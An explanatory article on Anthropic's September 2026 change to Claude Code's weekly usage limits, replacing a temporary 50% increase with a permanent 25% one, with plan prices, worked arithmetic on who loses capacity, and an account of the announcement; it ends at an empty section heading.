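# Anthropic's 17% cut to Claude Code's weekly usage limits in September 2026

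## How Claude Code's usage limits work

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and Claude Code reads the files it needs, writes code, runs it and fixes what fails. Individuals can get it through a flat monthly subscription to Claude, which limits how much they can use the models every five hours and every week. On September 14, 2026, Anthropic replaced a temporary 50% increase in the weekly limit with a permanent 25% increase, leaving subscribers on the affected plans with about 17% less weekly use of Claude Code than the day before.

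### Why an agent uses more than a chat

AI companies measure a model's work in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A short question and its answer may take a few hundred tokens. An agent uses far more because a language model keeps no memory between steps, so the software has to resend the whole history of the task each time. VibeUsage's *Claude usage limits*, a guide from the maker of a usage tracker, explains that this history contains the user's messages, the contents of every file Claude has read and the results of every command it has run.

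The effect grows quickly with the length of the task. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the model has read 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens after *n* steps. That is 110,000 tokens for a ten-step task and 10.1 million for a hundred-step task, or about 92 times as many tokens for ten times as many steps.

Caching reduces the cost because Anthropic stores the unchanged part of the history and charges less for reading it again. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, in January 2026 the company charged $5 per million tokens for Opus 4.5 to read new text, $6.25 to put text into the cache and $0.50 to read cached text. At those prices, the reading in the hundred-step task would cost about $50 without a cache and about $6 with one. Even with caching, the task is a large amount of work for a single request, and a programmer may run several such tasks at once. Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices*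 notes that how fast an allowance runs down also depends on the choice of model and the effort level, a setting for how much work the model puts into a reply.

### Plans and prices in August 2026

The free version of Claude does not include Claude Code. The paid plans that did include it in August 2026 were these:

| Plan | Price per month | Allowance per five-hour session (Pro = 1) |
|---|---|---|
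| Pro | $20, or $17 with annual billing | 1 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5 |
| Max 20x | $200 | 20 |
| Team, standard seat | $25, or $20 with annual billing | 1.25 |
| Team, premium seat | $125, or $100 with annual billing | 6.25 |
| Enterprise, seat-based | Flat fee per seat | A set allowance per seat |
| Enterprise, consumption-based | $20 per seat, plus all use at API rates | No allowance and no cap |

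The Pro and Team prices on Anthropic's later help pages, *What is the Pro plan?* and *What is the Team plan?*, are the same as in January 2026. The Team multiples come from the later Team page. Each member of a Team plan has a separate allowance that colleagues cannot use.

With monthly billing, Pro, Max 5x and both Team seats cost $20 a month for each Pro-sized session allowance, while the $200 Max 20x plan cost $10. Max 20x was therefore the best value by session allowance, but the weekly limit changed the comparison considerably.

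Enterprise customers had either a seat-based or a consumption-based contract. Seat-based contracts charge a flat fee that includes a usage allowance. Anthropic no longer offers them to new customers, and existing customers move to consumption-based contracts at their next renewal, according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*. Under a consumption-based contract, the seat fee, listed at $20 in Licenseware's *Anthropic Split the Enterprise Seat From the Meter*, buys only access. The company then pays for every token at API rates, the prices Anthropic charges for metered use of its models. Since these customers have no included allowance, Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* lists no usage limits for them, and a change to the weekly limit does not affect them. Their administrators can set spending caps.

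### The five-hour limit and the weekly limit

On every plan with an allowance, the same work counted toward both the five-hour limit and the weekly limit. According to Anthropic, the five-hour period starts with the user's first message, and the full allowance returns when the period ends, so someone who begins at 9:00 has a fresh session at 14:00. The weekly limit resets at a fixed day and time that Anthropic assigns to the account, regardless of when the user starts work. Anthropic does not suggest that unused allowance carries over.

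Scripts that run Claude Code unattended also count toward these limits when they are signed in to a subscription. Anthropic had announced that it would change this but paused the change on June 15, 2026, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026).

A user can run out of weekly allowance with a fresh five-hour session available, because the weekly limit covers far fewer full sessions than fit in a week. In *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), a lawsuit over the "20x" label, the subscriber Karl Kahn alleged that one session on Max 20x had used 15% of the week's allowance, Quartz (2026) reported. At that rate, six full sessions use 90% of the weekly allowance and the seventh exhausts it, although 33 sessions could fit in a week. If the account resets early on Monday and the user fills three sessions a day, the weekly allowance runs out on Wednesday. A new session becomes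 available a few hours later, but the user can't use Claude Code within the plan until the following Monday. The 15% figure comes from one heavy user on one plan, and lighter users may never reach the weekly limit.

A subscriber who reaches either limit can wait for it to reset or move to a larger plan, whose limits apply immediately. Max 20x subscribers could not move to a larger individual plan in August 2026 because they were already on the largest one.

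The remaining option is to buy usage credits, which Anthropic bills at API rates. Once a subscriber has enabled and bought credits, Claude Code continues past either limit until the balance runs out or spending reaches a monthly cap the subscriber has set. Buying credits does not make the limits reset sooner, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. Anthropic discounts larger prepayments, and its *Buy usage bundles* lists $50 of credit for $45 and $1,000 of credit for $700. A programmer can also connect Claude Code to a separate API account and pay for all use there. According to Anthropic, members of seat-based Enterprise plans have to ask an administrator to enable credits or to move them from a standard seat to a premium one.

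### How weekly limits began

Before August 28, 2025, subscribers had the five-hour limit but no weekly one. Anthropic announced weekly limits by email on July 28, and thebestmoshe (2025) posted the full text on the forum Hacker News the same day, under the title *Claude Code weekly rate limits*. The email introduced an overall weekly limit and a separate one for Opus 4, then Anthropic's largest model. Anthropic estimated, based on usage at the time, that the limits would affect fewer than 5% of users.

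The company gave several reasons. Some subscribers were sharing accounts or reselling access, which broke its rules. Others were running Claude continuously in the background, which was allowed but took up shared capacity. In posts that Willison (2025) quoted, Anthropic called these continuous uses "remarkable" and said it wanted to support them, but described a few as very costly. One user on a $200 plan had used the model for tens of thousands of dollars' worth of work.

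The 5% figure was Anthropic's estimate and covered all subscribers, including those who rarely used the product. Terretta, a commenter on the Hacker News post, argued that the share among professional programmers could be significantly higher, since most online services have only a minority of heavy users. The email did not include a separate figure for professional programmers. Other commenters objected that they could not see how much of their allowance was left and so limited their use more than necessary. Anthropic now shows the remaining allowance in the account settings, and the `/usage` command shows it inside Claude Code.

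Anthropic also told subscribers roughly how many hours of work to expect in a week. The Max 5x figures appear in the email, and VentureBeat reported those for Max 20x.

| Plan | Sonnet 4, hours per week | Opus 4, hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Max 5x | 140–280 | 15–35 |
| Max 20x | 240–480 | 24–40 |

A week has 168 hours, so only people running several copies of Claude Code at once could reach the higher Sonnet figures. For twice the price of the cheaper plan, a Max 20x subscriber could expect only about 1.7 times as many hours of Sonnet 4 per week and, at the upper end of the range, five more hours of Opus 4.

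These ranges are out of date because they describe Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which Anthropic had listed as legacy models by January 2026. A newer model may use more or fewer tokens in an hour. The newest absolute figures, from Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* in December 2025, are at least 225 messages every five hours on Max 5x and at least 900 on Max 20x. These figures assume fairly short conversations with one of the less demanding models. They also cover a single session, so they do not show how much coding a subscriber can do in a week. Anthropic's later descriptions of the plans give multiples of Pro and no token counts, so subscribers cannot work out from them how much usage a weekly limit allows.

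### What "5x" and "20x" measured

The 5x and 20x labels referred to usage per five-hour session. In July 2025 the sales page for Max, Anthropic's *Where builders push boundaries*, offered 5x and 20x more usage "per session than Pro" and noted that additional limits applied. But Anthropic's *How much does the Max plan cost?*, from late 2025, promised 5 and 20 times more usage than Pro without mentioning sessions. The January 2026 pricing page did the same, with a footnote stating only that usage limits applied.

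The weekly multiples were much smaller, at least for Sonnet 4. Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026) reports calculations from the lawsuit that put Max 5x's weekly limit at 3.5 times Pro's and Max 20x's at six times Pro's. Combined with the hour ranges above, those ratios imply a limit of 40 to 80 hours a week on Pro.

They also reverse the comparison of value, since a Pro-sized week of Sonnet 4 cost $20 on Pro, about $29 on Max 5x and about $33 on Max 20x. The larger plans mainly let subscribers work faster within a session. Those who used every session fully ran out sooner, because a Max 5x week held only seven-tenths as many full sessions as a Pro week, and a Max 20x week only three-tenths. These ratios rest on 2025 figures for one model, so they may not describe the plans in August 2026. After Anthropic renamed the plans later that year, its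 plan table also listed weekly multiples, which were five times Pro for the $100 plan and ten times Pro for the $200 plan.

### One allowance for chat and code

Claude Code and the Claude chat apps share the same weekly usage limit, so a subscriber who spends Monday on long research chats has less left for programming on Tuesday. Anthropic described the limits this way in December 2025, before the summer's changes, and again after them, in *Understanding usage and length limits* as it stood on October 29, 2026.

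Claude Code, the chat apps and Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, all draw on a single allowance. However, Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) temporarily raised the weekly limit by 50% in Claude Code only. Anthropic's help pages do not explain how one product can have a higher limit than the others when they share an allowance.

At least two arrangements would fit both descriptions. If the weekly limit before May 13, 2026 was 100 units, Anthropic could have added 50 units that only Claude Code could use, or it could have kept the limit at 100 and counted work in Claude Code at two-thirds of its usual weight. A person who used only Claude Code would get 150 units of work either way. A person who had already spent 60 units on chat would have 90 units of work left in Claude Code under the first arrangement and 60 under the second. The advertised percentage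 is therefore exact only for subscribers who did all their work in Claude Code. Those who also used chat had no published way to calculate what they had gained.

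## How the limits changed between March and August 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic tightened Claude Code's five-hour limit and then doubled it. In mid-May it raised the weekly limit by half, initially for two months, and later moved the end date four times. By August, a third of subscribers' weekly Claude Code limit came from this temporary increase, which was about to expire.

### Faster use at peak hours

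The March changes depended on the time of day. From March 13 to 28, Anthropic (2026) doubled the five-hour allowance outside weekday peak hours, which ran from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time. The bonus applied to the chat apps and Claude Cowork as well as Claude Code, and the extra usage did not count toward the weekly limit.

While that offer was still running, Anthropic began to count peak-hour work more heavily toward the five-hour session limits on the free, Pro and Max plans. The weekly limit stayed the same. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on March 27 that Thariq, an Anthropic employee, had explained the change in a thread on X after users had complained for days that their sessions were running out early.

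As a hypothetical example, if peak-hour work counted one and a half times toward the session limit, a task that used 80% of a session in the evening would need 120% in the morning. The user would run out before finishing and have to wait for the next session. Users who could move heavy work outside peak hours lost little. The peak covered five hours of a nine-to-five workday in New York, but only two in San Francisco.

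Thariq expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. The rule affected Pro subscribers most, while only around 2% of Max 20x subscribers would notice a real difference. The 7% appears to include free-plan users, who could not use Claude Code, so it is a poor estimate of how many programmers the rule affected.

### Larger sessions from May 6

On May 6, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it was doubling Claude Code's five-hour limits on the Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans and ending the peak-hour rule in Claude Code for Pro and Max. Both changes took effect that day and had no end date. The announcement did not mention the chat apps or the free plan, where the peak-hour rule had also applied.

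Anthropic linked the higher limits to new computing capacity, including a SpaceX data center. Chief executive Dario Amodei said at the company's developer conference the same day that the SpaceX deal was intended to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

Anthropic left the weekly limit unchanged on May 6, so heavy users benefited less from the larger session limit. If the weekly limit was 100 units and the session limit rose from 10 units to 20, a subscriber could fill ten sessions a week before the change and only five after it. A programmer who filled two sessions a day would have reached the weekly limit in five days before the change and in two and a half days after it.

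The doubling therefore helped people who worked in short bursts and often ran into the five-hour limit. Those who already used their whole weekly allowance could work faster but could not do more work in a week.

### The terms of the 50% increase

A week later, on May 13, Anthropic also raised the weekly limit by 50%. The increase was to last until 6 p.m. Pacific time on July 13, according to Hassann's *Claude Code Weekly Limits Just Jumped 50% Through July 13*, an article from the software company Apidog. In the example above, the weekly limit rose from 100 units to 150, enough for seven and a half of the larger sessions.

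Anthropic set out the conditions on a help page that it revised each time the end date moved. The earliest version with a known text is Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), from July. These were the main terms:

- The increase applied to the weekly limit and left the five-hour limit alone.
- It covered Claude Code in the terminal, code editors, the desktop app and the browser. The limits for chat and Claude Cowork did not change.
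- Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise subscribers received it automatically. The free plan and consumption-based Enterprise seats did not qualify.
- After the end date, weekly limits in Claude Code would "return to their standard levels", with no change to the subscriber's plan or bill.

Anthropic kept the last of these terms in the July 18 and late August versions of the page, changing only the date. So from at least July, subscribers who checked the page could see that the company had committed to 150 units only until a stated day and planned to go back to 100.

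### The plan for scripts

Anthropic also planned to change how it counted the work of unattended scripts. Use of the Claude Agent SDK, a software kit for building scripts and other programs on Anthropic's agent, would have counted against monthly credits instead of the subscription limits.

The plan would have left a programmer who ran scripts overnight with more of the weekly limit for work during the day. The size of the credit would have determined how much the scripts could run. Because Anthropic paused the plan on June 15, someone who used 60 of 150 units on scripts that summer still had only 90 left for everything else in Claude Code.

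In October Anthropic added monthly API credits to its Max and Team plans, which scripts can use when they run with an API key.

### Which plans kept Fable 5

In July, Anthropic also began letting subscribers spend up to half of their weekly limit on Claude Fable 5 at no extra cost, a change that the percentages do not reflect. Anthropic had released Fable 5, then its most capable model for general use, on June 9, withdrawn it three days later because of US export controls, and restored it on July 1.

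Anthropic meant this to be temporary. Noqta (2026) reported that it first set the end date for July 7, then moved it to July 12 and then to July 19. After that, every subscriber was to pay for Fable 5 with usage credits, at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million tokens written. The price per token read was twice what Anthropic had charged for Opus 4.5 in January.

The company dropped part of this plan just before the deadline. On July 18, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the new terms in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026). From July 20, Max subscribers and Team members with premium seats would keep Fable 5 in their plans, again for up to half of the weekly limit. Pro subscribers and Team members with standard seats would need credits to use it.

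Willison attributed the original plan to concerns about computing capacity and the reversal to competition, above all from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He doubted that people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. This is his own interpretation, but it fits the fact that the more expensive subscriptions kept Fable 5.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026) let subscribers who lost the included access claim a one-time $100 credit. At the prices above, that would pay for 10 million input tokens or 2 million output tokens, before any discount for cached text. Team plans received $100 per standard seat, up to $2,500 per team, so a team with 50 standard seats got $50 per seat. Subscribers had to claim the credit by August 2 and spend it by September 17.

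The plans that kept Fable 5 had no separate allowance for it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that Fable draws on the same weekly limit as the other models and uses it up faster. A Max subscriber who had already used 80% of the week's allowance on other models therefore had 20% left for Fable 5.

For Pro subscribers, the 50% increase in the weekly limit therefore continued after July 19, but none of it could go toward Fable 5.

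### Five end dates

Published accounts disagree on how often Anthropic extended the 50% increase. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic announces a 25% increase to Claude Code limits* counts four extensions over the summer. *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (2026), by the blogger Jeroen Vonk, calls the August 18 extension the fourth, although the dates it lists show only three by then. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (2026), by the software blogger paddo, counts "at least four end dates" but leaves August 19 off its list.

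Anthropic's original announcement, as paddo quotes it, gives July 13 as the end date for the increase. Versions of the company's help page give July 19, August 19 and August 31. Anthropic's posts of August 29, reproduced in Reece (2026), kept the increase in place until a new limit began on September 14.

| Date of announcement | Last day of the increase | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 | July 13 | 62 days |
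| Mid-July | July 19 | 68 days |
| July 18 | August 19 | 99 days |
| August 18 | August 31 | 111 days |
| August 29 | September 13 | 124 days |

The increase thus had five end dates and four extensions, and it lasted twice as long as Anthropic had first announced. Notebookcheck's count is correct.

Anthropic gave subscribers little notice, moving the July 19 and August 19 deadlines one day ahead and the August 31 deadline two days ahead. A team deciding on August 17 how much work to give Claude Code that week had to assume that its limit would drop on Wednesday night.

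The deadlines could also fall in the middle of a subscriber's week, because each account resets at its own time. For example, someone who had used 110 of 150 units when the increase ended would already have been over the standard limit of 100. Anthropic's help page did not explain whether they would have to stop until the next reset.

paddo argued that the repeated extensions turned a temporary offer into the normal level. After about sixteen weeks, in his view, users thought of 150 units as their limit and would regard any return to the standard as a cut. He also suggested that Anthropic could not easily end the increase in July because it was already in a dispute with subscribers over Fable 5.

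The timing is consistent with that suggestion. Both offers were due to end on July 19, and Anthropic's help page showed the extended increase on July 18, the day Willison quoted the new Fable 5 terms. But the help page gave no reason for the extension, and spare computing capacity or competition from OpenAI could explain it equally well.

### The August 18 message

When Anthropic moved the deadline to August 31, it also commented for the first time on what might happen afterwards. By Vonk's account, the company hoped to make the increase permanent but warned that strong demand for its models might make capacity tight over the following weeks. IT之家's *Anthropic 延长 Claude Code 每周使用额度 50% 加成至 8 月 31 日* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, similarly described Anthropic as exploring whether to make the higher limit a fixed part of its plans. (The report wrongly dates the start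 of the increase to July 19.)

Neither account describes a promise, but the message gave subscribers some reason to expect that they would keep the full 150 units. The warning about capacity suggested that they might not. Vonk explained this combination by saying that a company has to honor a permanent limit even on its busiest day but can end a promotion on a date it chooses. He noted that Anthropic had doubled the five-hour limit permanently when it announced new capacity in May, but had offered the weekly increase only for a fixed period.

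Vonk's own habits partly support paddo's view that users had adjusted to the higher limit. He had begun to schedule heavy work for the morning after his weekly reset, when he had the most allowance. But he had also read the end date and planned for it. The jobs he had to run every week still fit within the standard limit, and he used the extra allowance for experiments and large rewrites that he could postpone.

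He advised others not to count on another extension. Anthropic had updated its help page with the new deadline but still stated there that limits would return to standard after August 31.

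## What changed on September 14 and who lost capacity

On Monday, September 14, Anthropic replaced the temporary 50% increase with the permanent 25% one. If the standard limit before May 13 was 100 units of work a week, subscribers had 150 units until September 13 and 125 from the next day. Only those who used more than 125 units in a week had to cut back. They were mostly people who ran several agents at once, left agents working unattended or relied on the most expensive models.

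### The arithmetic of the two baselines

| Period | Weekly limit | Compared with the old standard | Compared with the summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 13 | 100 | 0 | −33.3% |
| May 13 to September 13 | 150 | +50% | 0 |
| From September 14 | 125 | +25% | −16.7% |

Both percentages in the last row are correct, and both appear in Anthropic's August 29 posts, which Reece copied in full, with the second rounded to 17%. They are easy to misread because they start from different amounts. If the original limit is 100 units, going from a 50% increase to a 25% increase lowers it from 150 units to 125, a loss of one-sixth rather than a quarter. Getting back to 150 would take a 20% increase.

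Anthropic thus kept half of the capacity it had added in May. Under the terms on its help page, the limit would have returned to 100 when the temporary increase ended, a cut of one-third. A subscriber who had planned for that cut got 25 units more than expected.

The subscription price stayed the same, so the cost per unit of usage changed only for subscribers who used their full weekly limit. They paid 20% more per unit than in the summer and 20% less than before May 13. The French trade publication Le Monde Informatique cautioned in *Claude Code : ses limites hebdomadaires actuelles réduites de 17 %* (September 16) that the change was not, strictly speaking, a 25% price rise.

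### What stayed the same

Anthropic cut only the weekly limit, according to *Claude Code's September Rate Limit Change Is a Cut*, an article by the software vendor MindStudio. The five-hour limit, which Anthropic had doubled in May, did not change, so subscribers could work as fast within a session as they had all summer. They could still buy usage credits at API rates after reaching the weekly limit.

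The August 29 posts covered only Claude Code, as the temporary increase had, so limits for the chat apps and Claude Cowork did not change. People who used both chat and Claude Code may have lost more or less than 17% of their coding capacity, depending on how Anthropic applied the higher limit to the shared allowance.

Suppose a subscriber spends 60 units a week on chat. If Anthropic added extra units that only Claude Code could use, the subscriber had 90 units left for coding in the summer and 65 after September 14, a loss of 28%. If Anthropic instead counted coding work at a reduced weight, the amount left for coding fell from 60 units to 50, a loss of 17%.

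Subscribers whose plans included Fable 5 could use up to half of their weekly limit on it. If Anthropic calculated that half from the current Claude Code limit, the Fable 5 allowance fell from 75 units to 62.5.

One smaller change helped subscribers. In auto mode, Claude Code decides whether to carry out an action without asking the user each time, and a separate model checks the actions in the background. According to MindStudio, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team in mid-August, and Anthropic no longer counts those checks toward the limits. A task in auto mode would then use slightly less of the allowance than before, but MindStudio does not say how much less, so it is unclear how much of the cut this offset.

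### Coverage by plan

The new limit applied to Pro, Max 5x, Max 20x, both kinds of Team seat and seat-based Enterprise plans. The same plans had received the temporary 50% increase, so every group of subscribers that lost it got the 25% increase instead.

The percentages were the same on every plan, so subscribers with larger limits lost more work. According to the multiples in the Kahn lawsuit, the weekly limit on Max 20x was six times Pro's. By that measure, a Max 20x subscriber who used the full limit lost six times as much work as a Pro subscriber who did the same. That loss was as much as Pro's entire weekly limit in the summer. Anthropic's plan table from after the October renaming lists a multiple of ten. If that ratio already applied in September, the Max 20x subscriber lost ten times as much as the Pro subscriber.

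For seat-based Enterprise customers, the permanent increase ends at their next renewal, when Anthropic moves them to consumption-based contracts. Companies already on those contracts didn't gain capacity in May or lose any in September. The change did not affect the free plan either.

### The 83.3% threshold

A weekly limit affects only people who would otherwise exceed it. When the limit fell from 150 units of work in the summer to 125 in September, people who wanted to do 125 or fewer a week lost nothing. Those who wanted to do between 125 and 150 lost the amount above 125, and those who wanted to do more lost 25 units.

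| Work wanted per week | Done before May 13 | Done in the summer | Done from September 14 | Loss since the summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | None |
| 110 | 100 | 110 | 110 | None |
| 130 | 100 | 130 | 125 | 3.8% |
| 150 | 100 | 150 | 125 | 16.7% |
| 200 | 100 | 150 | 125 | 16.7% |

The subscriber who wants 110 units is better off than in early May and no worse off than in August. None of the changes to the weekly limit affected the subscriber who wants 80.

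The threshold of 125 units is 83.3% of the summer limit, so a subscriber who regularly finished a summer week below that percentage could do the same work after September 14. The usage display would show a higher percentage, because each unit now takes up 1.2 times as much of the limit. A week's work that used 60% of the limit in August would now use 72%, and work that used 90% would exceed the new limit. This fits MindStudio's expectation that light and moderate users would notice little.

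People whose work comes in bursts, such as before a release, can reach the new limit even if their usual week is light. Suppose a programmer wants 80, 150, 90 and 140 units over four weeks. The average is 115, below the new limit of 125, but the second and fourth weeks are now capped at 125. The programmer gets 420 units instead of 460, a loss of 8.7%. The two quiet weeks leave 80 units unused, but these do not help if unused allowance does not carry over.

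### When the week runs out

Someone who used the whole summer limit of 150 units, spread evenly over five working days, used 30 a day. At that pace, the new limit of 125 units lasts about 4.2 days. If the account resets before work on Monday and the working day is eight hours, the allowance runs out about 80 minutes into Friday.

Someone who spread the same work over all seven days would reach the limit after about 5.8 days. In both cases the subscriber can keep the old pace and stop early, or do one-sixth less each day and last the whole week.

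Subscribers who reach the limit lose the hours just before their weekly reset, so the reset time can affect how inconvenient that is. If the week resets on Thursday morning, the lost hours fall on Wednesday. Someone who works weekends and whose week resets on Monday might lose most of Sunday.

### What a team loses

Ten fully used seats provided 1,500 units a week in the summer and 1,250 after the change, a loss equal to about 1.7 seats at the summer limit. Restoring the old total takes twelve seats (12 × 125 = 1,500). With monthly billing, the two additional seats cost a Team customer $50 a month if standard and $250 if premium, which raises the bill for ten seats of the same kind by 20%.

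This calculation works only if two more people can take on the work. Team members cannot use each other's allowances, so the original ten programmers would still stop at 125 units each.

Most teams probably do not use every seat fully. Suppose three of ten programmers need 150 units a week and the other seven need 60. The team loses 75 units, half a seat's worth at the summer limit, while the seven lighter users leave 455 units unused. Buying two more seats would not help the three who run out. If those three have standard seats, the team could upgrade them to premium for a total of $300 more a month or pay for their extra work with credits.

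Le Monde Informatique wrote that a team that had sized its activity to the temporary capacity would have to reduce its usage, accept more interruptions or pay for more capacity if its workload stayed the same. The team could also give some work, such as a large migration, to a programmer with allowance to spare. This would add no subscription costs, but handing over the work could take time.

### Which habits reach the limit

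A person who writes each request and reads each answer uses Claude Code only as fast as they can follow it, which might mean dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) contrasted this limit with automated workloads, which can make usage grow very quickly.

For example, an agent that uses two units an hour would use 80 units in a 40-hour working week, which is below every version of the limit. Two such agents running side by side would need 160. They would have reached the summer limit after 37.5 hours, on Friday afternoon, and would reach the new limit after 31.25 hours, late on Thursday. A single agent running day and night would also reach the new limit, after 62.5 hours instead of 75.

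When Anthropic introduced weekly limits in 2025, it told Max 20x subscribers that heavy Opus users would reach the limits sooner if they had large codebases or several copies of Claude Code open.

By September 2026, according to MindStudio, one Claude Code session could by default run up to 20 sub-agents at once, each working on part of the task. A user could therefore start a lot of parallel work with one request, without opening several copies of Claude Code and perhaps without realizing how quickly it would use up the weekly limit.

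Working in large codebases also uses up the allowance faster, because the agent reads more files and the software resends their contents at every step.

Le Monde Informatique says developers can get more out of caching by putting fixed text, such as project rules and tool definitions, at the start of the prompt, before text that changes, such as a timestamp.

The choice of model can affect how much work a user gets done within the weekly limit more than the cut does. In *Claude Max $100 vs $200*, Dobrushskiy estimated in early 2026 that Opus used about five times as much of the allowance as Sonnet. Dobrushskiy develops Botfarm, a program that assigns programming tickets to Claude Code agents, and ran about 95% of that work on Opus.

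If the ratio still held in September, a subscriber who used 150 units entirely on Opus could fit the same tasks into 125 units by moving about 21% of them to Sonnet. Those tasks would use about 6 units instead of about 31, saving the necessary 25. This assumes Sonnet can complete them in about as many steps as Opus. The saving would be smaller if the subscriber had to use Opus to fix Sonnet's mistakes.

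Short questions, small edits and occasional debugging are unlikely to bring anyone near 125 units. Modest automated jobs that run regularly can be safe too. Vonk's weekly jobs, for example, were never at risk, and the cut affected only projects he could postpone. A subscriber who kept essential work within 100 units and treated the rest as a bonus had 50 units for postponable projects in the summer and 25 afterward.

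### Full sessions in a week

Because the session limit stayed the same, the cut can also be measured in full five-hour sessions per week. Kahn's allegation that one Max 20x session used 15% of the weekly limit is a starting point for that calculation. The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max* reports that Kahn moved to that plan in April 2026 but does not say when the session took place.

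If the session took place before Anthropic doubled the session limit on May 6, it used 15 of the 100 units in a standard week. After the doubling, a full session would have used 30. In that case, the summer limit of 150 units allowed five full sessions a week, and the new limit allows about 4.2.

Dobrushskiy's measurements support the 15% figure for Max 20x and add one for Max 5x. Botfarm recorded the five-hour and weekly percentages from Anthropic's usage data about once a minute between February 22 and March 1, 2026. Dobrushskiy added up the rises in the five-hour percentage and compared the total with the weekly percentage. On Max 20x, the equivalent of 1.46 full sessions used 22% of the weekly limit, or 15.1% per session. On Max 5x, the equivalent of 9.76 sessions used 80% of the limit in a longer record, or 8.2% per session, and a shorter record gave 8.9%.

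| Period | Full sessions per week, Max 20x (15%) | Full sessions per week, Max 5x (8.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 6 | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| May 6 to May 12 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| May 13 to September 13 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| From September 14 | 4.2 | 7.6 |

Only the first row is based on measurements or allegations. The other rows are based on the assumptions that Anthropic exactly doubled the session limit, did not change the standard weekly limit until September, and applied the advertised percentages to a subscriber who used only Claude Code.

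The weekly limit allows 25% more work than it did in April but fewer full sessions, because each session is now twice as large. The new Max 20x weekly limit equals about 8.3 sessions of the old size.

A Max 20x subscriber who runs agents heavily can notice the cut early in the week. Suppose the account resets on Monday morning and the subscriber works at an even pace, using the full limit of sessions that start at 9:00, 14:00 and 19:00 each day. In the summer, the weekly allowance would have lasted until 19:00 on Tuesday. Under the new limit, it runs out at about 14:50 that day, 50 minutes into the second session.

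These numbers depend on when Kahn's session took place. If it was after May 13, the session used 15% of a 150-unit week, or 22.5 units. A summer week would then have held 6.7 full sessions, and a week under the new limit would hold 5.6. A date before May 13 fits Dobrushskiy's data better, since 15.1% of a week in March would have become about 20% under the summer limits.

Dobrushskiy's Max 20x record covers only 1.9 days, and no session in it went above 47% of its limit, so the figure for a full session is an extrapolation. The Max 5x record is more reliable because it covers 5.1 days and includes sessions that reached 100%.

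Dobrushskiy calculated that Max 20x had about 2.2 times the weekly capacity of the cheaper Max 5x plan. This is closer to the ratio of 2 in Anthropic's later plan table than to the lawsuit's 1.7, so the lawsuit's multiples may understate how much Max 20x subscribers who mainly use Opus lost.

### The missing figures

These calculations do not give the new limit in tokens or hours, because Anthropic has not published it in either form. On September 4, paddo reported that individual plans still had no figures under the new limit and that nobody outside Anthropic could convert 125 units into tokens.

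Adding 25% to the hours Anthropic published in 2025 would not give a useful estimate of the new limits. Those hours are out of date, and the ranges for Sonnet 4 are too wide to show a one-sixth cut, since their upper ends are twice their lower ends.

The share of subscribers who lost capacity is also unknown. Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that weekly limits would affect fewer than 5% of them, and Vonk notes that the company had not updated that estimate. Even a current count of people who reached the summer limit would be too low, because it would leave out everyone who used between 125 and 150 units. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to publish the share of subscribers who went above 83.3% of the summer limit, preferably broken down by plan.

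Users could check the size of the cut with Dobrushskiy's method, because the session limit stayed the same. If the weekly limit fell from 150 to 125 units, each full session should use 1.2 times as large a share of it as before. On the assumptions above, that share would rise from 20% to 24% on Max 20x and from about 11% to 13% on Max 5x. The comparison would need records from before and after September 14, with a similar mix of models and little use of the chat apps. No user appears to have published such a comparison.

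## How Anthropic announced and explained the cut

Anthropic announced the new limit in a two-post thread on X on Saturday, August 29, sixteen days before it took effect. The company described a permanent 25% increase in the first post and a 17% reduction in the second, and gave no reason in either. Critics accused it of presenting a cut as a raise, and some said it had deleted an earlier version of the thread.

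### The two posts

Both posts came from ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's account for developers. The first began, "Starting September 14, we're permanently raising standard weekly limits in Claude Code by 25%". It listed the eligible plans and said the current 50% increase would stay in place until then. In the second post, Anthropic called the change "a 17% reduction" from that day's limits and promised "exciting changes that will make it feel like you're getting more from Claude", with more "visibility and control" over usage.

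Readers could work out the reduction from the first post only if they knew what "standard" meant. Anthropic's help page had used the word since at least July for the limit without the temporary increase, but the post did not repeat that definition. A subscriber who took "standard" to mean their limit that day, 150 units, would have expected a 25% increase to 187.5 units. The actual new limit was 125 units, a third less. Reece, who copied out both posts the same day, needed several readings to conclude that the news was bad.

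On X, a post can spread without the rest of its thread. paddo recorded 5.4 million views for the first post by September 4, though views count appearances on a screen, not people. *Anthropic officially announced a permanent 25% increase in Claude Code quotas* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese technology site King of Computer Media, reported that the post had more than 16,000 likes by August 30. The article explained the reduction in its text but embedded only the first post.

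Users soon attached a Community Note to the first post. According to King of Computer Media, the note labeled the change a downgrade. It appeared directly under the post, so it reached people who never opened the thread. Volunteers write these notes to add context, and X publishes a note once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Accurate posts can also receive notes, so this one is evidence that raters thought the post needed context, but it doesn't show that Anthropic lied.

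### The reported deletion

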